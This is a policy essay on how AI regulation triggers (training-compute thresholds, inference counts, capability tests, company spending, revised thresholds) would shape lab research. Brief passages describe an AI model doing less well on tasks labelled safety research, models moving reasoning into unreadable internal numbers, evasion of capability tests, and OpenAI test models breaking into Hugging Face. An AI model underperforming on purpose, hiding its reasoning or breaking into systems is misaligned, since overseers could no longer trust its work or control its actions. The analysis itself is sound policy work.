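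A developer under a training compute limit could still give a permitted model more time to reason after training. Ruiloba Portilla notes that teaching a model to reason has raised scores on certain science and mathematics tests as much as ten times more training compute would. But the paper concludes that inference weakens such limits without making them ineffective.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem because their gains accumulate from year to year. At the estimated pace of progress, a lab that stayed at 10^24 FLOP would gain as much in one to three years as it would from a tenfold larger training run. The MIRI team's agreement would therefore also prohibit some research, including work that advances AI toward general human-level ability or makes the limits harder to verify. If governments could enforce this ban, it would remove the incentive to pursue efficiency. But it would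 be much harder to check than the limit on training, because training runs need thousands of chips, while finding a better algorithm may take only a few people and a small experiment.

### Compute for safety is not the same as safety research

OpenAI has already tried a voluntary minimum share. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then over the next four years. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI later said that it was keeping the commitment and that it had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. Critics pointed out that the original announcement had presented the pledge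 and the team together.

Both accounts could be true. The team might have received far less than 20% while everything OpenAI called safety added up to the promised amount. Nobody outside the company could check, because OpenAI hadn't defined what counted or published the figures. The pledge was also a share of a fixed quantity. If a company's compute triples every year, 20% of its starting compute is less than 1% of what it has three years later. Because the promise was voluntary, it can't show how a lab would behave under an audited legal minimum, but it does show how much an undefined share leaves open to interpretation.

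A lab could also spend the compute as promised but get less research from it. This could happen if the lab used an AI model for much of its research, and the model completed 50 of 100 coding tasks that the lab described as capability research but only 40 of 100 equally hard tasks described as safety research.

If that ratio held for all of the lab's research, 25% of its compute spent on safety would complete only as much research as 20% spent on capability. The lab would meet a 25% minimum but complete less safety research than legislators expected.

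An auditor following Dean and Larsen's steps would find nothing wrong, because the logs would record real safety projects using the stated amount of compute. To detect the gap, someone would have to give the model matched tasks under both descriptions. A regulator that set a minimum share could require labs to run that comparison on any model they use for safety research.

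## How other triggers would distort research

Labs have a reason to change whatever a trigger measures. Legislators unhappy with a plain training-compute threshold could count training compute more fully, count inference compute as well, test models for dangerous abilities, regulate companies by how much they spend, or keep revising the threshold. Labs could avoid some of these triggers much more easily than others. Avoiding most of them would leave the risk unchanged, but a lab facing a capability test can avoid regulation by making its model less dangerous.

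### The case for a plain threshold

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly defend them as an easy first step. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call the debate over whether capability thresholds would be better "misguided", because regulators can use compute to choose which models to examine and then test those models' capabilities. Similarly, American banking law requires closer supervision of banks with at least $250 billion in assets, but falling just below that threshold doesn't mean a bank is safe.

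*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that compute also has the advantage of being known before a model's release, unlike user numbers, for example. If a lab learns only after release that a law covers it, the law can't make it take care over the model's training data. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that a high compute threshold spares small developers without a separate exemption.

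In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker objects that the link between compute and risk is too unstable for even this purpose. She notes that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that nobody can reliably predict the scale at which a particular ability will appear. On one public leaderboard, the best score for models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

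Comparisons by model size overstate the problem, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 176 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens takes only about 5 × 10^23. But Hooker's wider point still holds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which defended thresholds in the GPT-4 period, noted that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That claim is much harder to defend now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

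It is acceptable for a first filter to flag some harmless models, because a closer look will clear them. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody checks the models that the filter lets through. Hooker's objection is therefore a bigger problem for the American state laws than for Europe's, since the European Commission can designate models below its threshold.

### Counting training more fully

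The simplest reform keeps training compute as the trigger and closes gaps in the rules for counting it, and Europe has gone furthest in doing this. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large training run as part of the same model, even if another company does the work on the provider's behalf. A lab therefore can't restart the count by giving a fine-tuned version a new name.

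Independent companies that modify another developer's model have more leeway. The European Commission regards them as providers only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, and even then their duties cover only the modification. If a lab released the parameters of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, another company could spend almost 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, nearly Europe's whole threshold, without becoming a provider. That is more than enough to teach a model to reason. OpenAI probably did this with GPT-4o using less than a tenth of the model's original training compute.

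This rule gives companies some reason to leave reasoning training to others, which does nothing to reduce risk. It also gives a lab that wants others to build on its largest models a small incentive to publish their training compute. Freshfields explains that if a company building on a model with systemic risk doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it, its limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is a tenth of the limit the company would have if it knew the true figure.

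Casper and colleagues would count much more of a project's development than European officials do, including the training of any teacher model and the project's discarded versions and failed experiments. They criticise DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of under $6 million for V3 because it excludes the training of an R1 model from which V3 partly learned. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends excluding discarded branches of a project, which Casper and colleagues think would create a loophole.

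A full count makes relabelling harder, but it also discourages experimentation. If a lab trains five candidate models with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each and keeps the best, it records 1.5 × 10^25. A lab that trains only one candidate records 3 × 10^24, though its model might be equally capable. Near the threshold, labs would have reason to run fewer large experiments and to look for ways to predict their results from small ones. That research is useful to labs even without the rule, and it would make capable models cheaper to train.

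Casper and colleagues would not count open models and data that a developer gets free from others, since anyone can use them. To stop a lab from releasing its own half-finished model and then treating it as free, they suggest still counting anything the developer released in the six months before a project began. A leading lab would probably find a six-month wait too long, but a slower one might accept it and release the parameters of a base model that it might otherwise have kept private.

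They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute. Data written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot. A lab that switched kinds of data to get under one threshold would run into the other.

Even carefully written rules leave some questions without an obvious answer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask what should happen if a lab uses a regulated model to discover a much more efficient design, then trains a small successor with it. If the successor is regulated because of its origin, every later model that uses the design might be too. If it isn't, labs can avoid the law by pursuing efficiency gains, which is the research they already most want to do.

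Officials also have to rely on the totals that labs report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to verify reported training compute. Nvidia's H100 chips contain counters that track operations, but the counters were designed for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Tamper-resistant meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

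### Counting inference

A legislature could try to remove the advantage of inference by adding all inference compute to a model's total, but the total would then rise with the model's popularity, whatever its capability. A model with 100 billion parameters that generates 100 billion tokens a day uses about 7 × 10^24 FLOP a year on inference. If its developer had trained it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it would pass Europe's threshold within a year of release, even if every answer were short and simple. A more capable model that three customers used for difficult biology might never reach it.

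Ord thinks including inference in the threshold would shift the law from regulating dangerous objects to regulating how people use them. Ord suggests a second tier instead. The law would cover any model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them to benefit from heavy inference. Ord concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

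When Ord proposed the second tier, reasoning models were new. Now that nearly all leading labs train their models to reason, the lower threshold would apply to most serious models, and the proposal would work much like a plain threshold of 10^24. Labs could still avoid the lower threshold by releasing a model without reasoning training and letting customers add it. But they would give up the training that currently adds the most capability per unit of compute, so few would choose this unless the duties were severe.

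*The Inference Gap* proposes duties for providers rather than a new trigger. Providers would declare the most reasoning that a user can request in a single call to the model, run dangerous-capability tests at that maximum, and keep full reasoning records for high-risk uses. Declaring a maximum seems easy, and evaluators would then know how much reasoning to allow in their tests. But if a legislature turned the maximum into a threshold, a lab could stay below it by dividing one long piece of reasoning among many short calls. *The Inference Gap* notes that an agent may already make hundreds of calls to finish one task. The threshold would therefore favour research on teams of agents, whose divided reasoning would be harder to follow.

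The record-keeping duty could have a worse side effect. A model can in principle do more of its reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read, and a lab that had to store every written step for auditors would have a new reason to develop models that do this. The proposal tries to prevent this by requiring labs to disclose hidden reasoning, as well as training methods that make written reasoning a less faithful guide to how a model reached its answer.

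The technology for monitoring inference is more developed than the law. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that major providers already run the underlying technology for fifteen. But the ratings assume a cooperative company, and none of the twenty would withstand a state-level operator. A company trying to stay under an inference threshold isn't fully cooperative either, since it could misreport which model it is running. Records of individual questions would also intrude on customers' privacy far more than records of a training run do.

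### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability trigger would apply to any model that passed a test of, for example, finding software vulnerabilities or planning the production of a pathogen, however its developer built it, so labs could not avoid the trigger by shifting from training to inference. In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* urged Congress to have a federal centre develop a definition along these lines and update it regularly.

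This trigger could also redirect research usefully. A lab whose model scored slightly too high on a biology test might filter dangerous material out of its training data, or look for ways to remove the knowledge after training. If these methods worked, the lab would escape the duties by reducing the risk they address. No other trigger rewards risk reduction as directly.

But a lab can get the same score by making the test weaker. To draw out what a model can do, evaluators have to give it good instructions, tools and enough time, which is called elicitation. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. An evaluator who lets it try once will probably see it fail, while one who lets it try 100 times has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The first evaluation is also cheaper, and nobody has to falsify anything. *The Inference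 Gap* makes a related point about fixed limits on reasoning, which is that a small model that reasons at length can outperform one fourteen times larger at ordinary settings.

A lab could also game the test by training the model to refuse the kinds of question that evaluators ask. The underlying knowledge would still be available to anyone who phrased a request differently or fine-tuned the refusals away. An official couldn't tell from the score alone whether the lab had removed the knowledge or only trained the model to refuse. Evaluators who are allowed to fine-tune the model would have a much better chance of telling.

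Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more basic problem. A lab has no duties until somebody finds the dangerous property, so it would have reason not to look for it and not to publish what it found. This would be especially harmful now, because the public relies on the largest labs for much of what it knows about the newest models. A capability test that labs ran on their own models would probably damage safety research more than any other trigger, because a team that got better at finding dangerous abilities would create legal duties for its employer.

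Making the test compulsory removes most of the incentive to stay ignorant, but the law then needs another way to decide who must take it. It could use training compute, with a threshold low enough to include efficient models and duties light enough that few labs would bother to avoid them. The heavier duties would depend on the test results, preferably from evaluators the lab doesn't choose. Small models would still go untested, and somebody would have to pay for many more tests.

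### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead of models. In their example, it would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would have duties for all its frontier work, including how it protects its algorithms from theft and uses models internally.

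This trigger gives a lab no reason to favor pre-training, reasoning or distillation, because a dollar spent on any of them counts the same. The largest labs spend billions of dollars on compute alone, so they couldn't realistically cut spending enough to avoid it. The law would also have applied to OpenAI when its test models broke into Hugging Face, however much compute the models had used, but whether OpenAI had to report the break-in would still have depended on the law's definition of a reportable incident.

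Developers would likely evade a spending trigger through accounting or company structure. One that spends $1.1 billion could classify $100 million of research as product engineering, or divide the work between two companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. American labour law, for example, has a test for integrated enterprises, and banking law has one for common control. With so few companies near the frontier, a sudden split would be easy to notice. Reclassified expenses are harder to spot, and a company could reclassify them for years without changing its research.

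If spending on safety research counted towards the total, that research could suffer slightly, because a lab near $1 billion could cut it to get below the threshold. The sample wording covers activity "intended to develop or train" advanced models, which clearly includes building a new model but may or may not include studying why existing models misbehave.

A spending threshold works least well for small, efficient companies. At DeepSeek's costs, a company could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, spend five times the training cost on experiments and still be under $1 billion. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek when they warn against ordinary measures of company size, such as headcount, which can also cover large firms from other industries that are only trying out AI. A threshold based on AI spending avoids covering those firms but can still miss a company like DeepSeek. Ball and Ramakrishnan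 accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case.

A lower spending threshold would cover more companies. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. But a lower threshold also has more companies near it, and those are the ones that could gain by rearranging their budgets to stay under it.

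### Revising the threshold

Any number set in law will go out of date, whatever it counts. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold in response to better algorithms or hardware, but it has no formula for when or by how much. Reviewing the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and European governments had urged a change and that the Commission hadn't committed to one. California's yearly recommendation takes effect only if the legislature adopts it.

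The two main reasons for revising a threshold call for opposite changes. As algorithms improve, a regulator who wants to keep covering the same abilities must lower the threshold. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, the figure the Reason Foundation gives, the threshold must fall eightfold every four years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26, so a regulator who wants to cover only a few leading models must raise the threshold.

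Labs will therefore prepare for whichever change they expect. If a European company planning a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP thought the threshold would soon rise to 10^26, it might delay hiring evaluators, which would reduce safety work. If it expected the threshold to fall, the ratchet effect would again give it reason to keep quiet about how little compute its models need, depriving regulators of the information they need to set the threshold well.

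Hooker proposes making the adjustment automatic by examining roughly the top 5% to 10% of models released each year, ranked on an index of several measures. The European Union defines its poverty line similarly, as 60% of median income, so nobody has to vote on a new figure when wages rise. An index would also give labs less reason to cut back on any one input.

If a regulator covered only the five highest-ranked of 100 models, the lab with the leading model could release four slightly different versions of it and push its rivals' models out of the top five. To prevent this, the regulator would have to treat such versions as one model. A developer also couldn't be sure where its model ranked until it knew what everybody else had released, so a ranking lacks the predictability that makes a compute threshold attractive.

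A schedule announced in advance would preserve more of that predictability. If a law halved its threshold every 16 months, revealing an efficiency breakthrough wouldn't bring the next cut forward, so labs would have less reason to hide their progress. But the threshold would be too high if algorithms improved faster than expected and too low if they improved more slowly, and legislators would be tempted to depart from the schedule.

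| Trigger | What it counts | What a lab could change | Cost of the change | Would the change reduce risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training threshold | Compute used to train one model | Use more inference; train slightly less | Low near the threshold, very high far above it | Only if the model ends up weaker |
| Fuller count of training | Also teacher models, synthetic data and discarded versions | Run fewer large experiments; build on others' open models; leave later training to other companies | Moderate | Rarely |
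| Training plus inference | Depends on the design: total use, reasoning per call, or training for heavy inference | Split reasoning into many calls; leave reasoning training to customers | Low for splitting calls, high for giving up reasoning | Rarely; could make reasoning harder to follow |
| Capability test | Performance on dangerous tasks | Remove the ability, test weakly, or train around the test | High for real removal, low for the others | Yes if the ability is gone; otherwise no, and officials know less |
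| Company spending | A year's AI research budget | Reclassify expenses; split the company; do more with less money | Low near the threshold, impractical for the largest labs | No |
| Revised threshold | Any of the above, with a number that moves | Delay compliance work; hide gains in efficiency | Low | No; can make the next revision less accurate |
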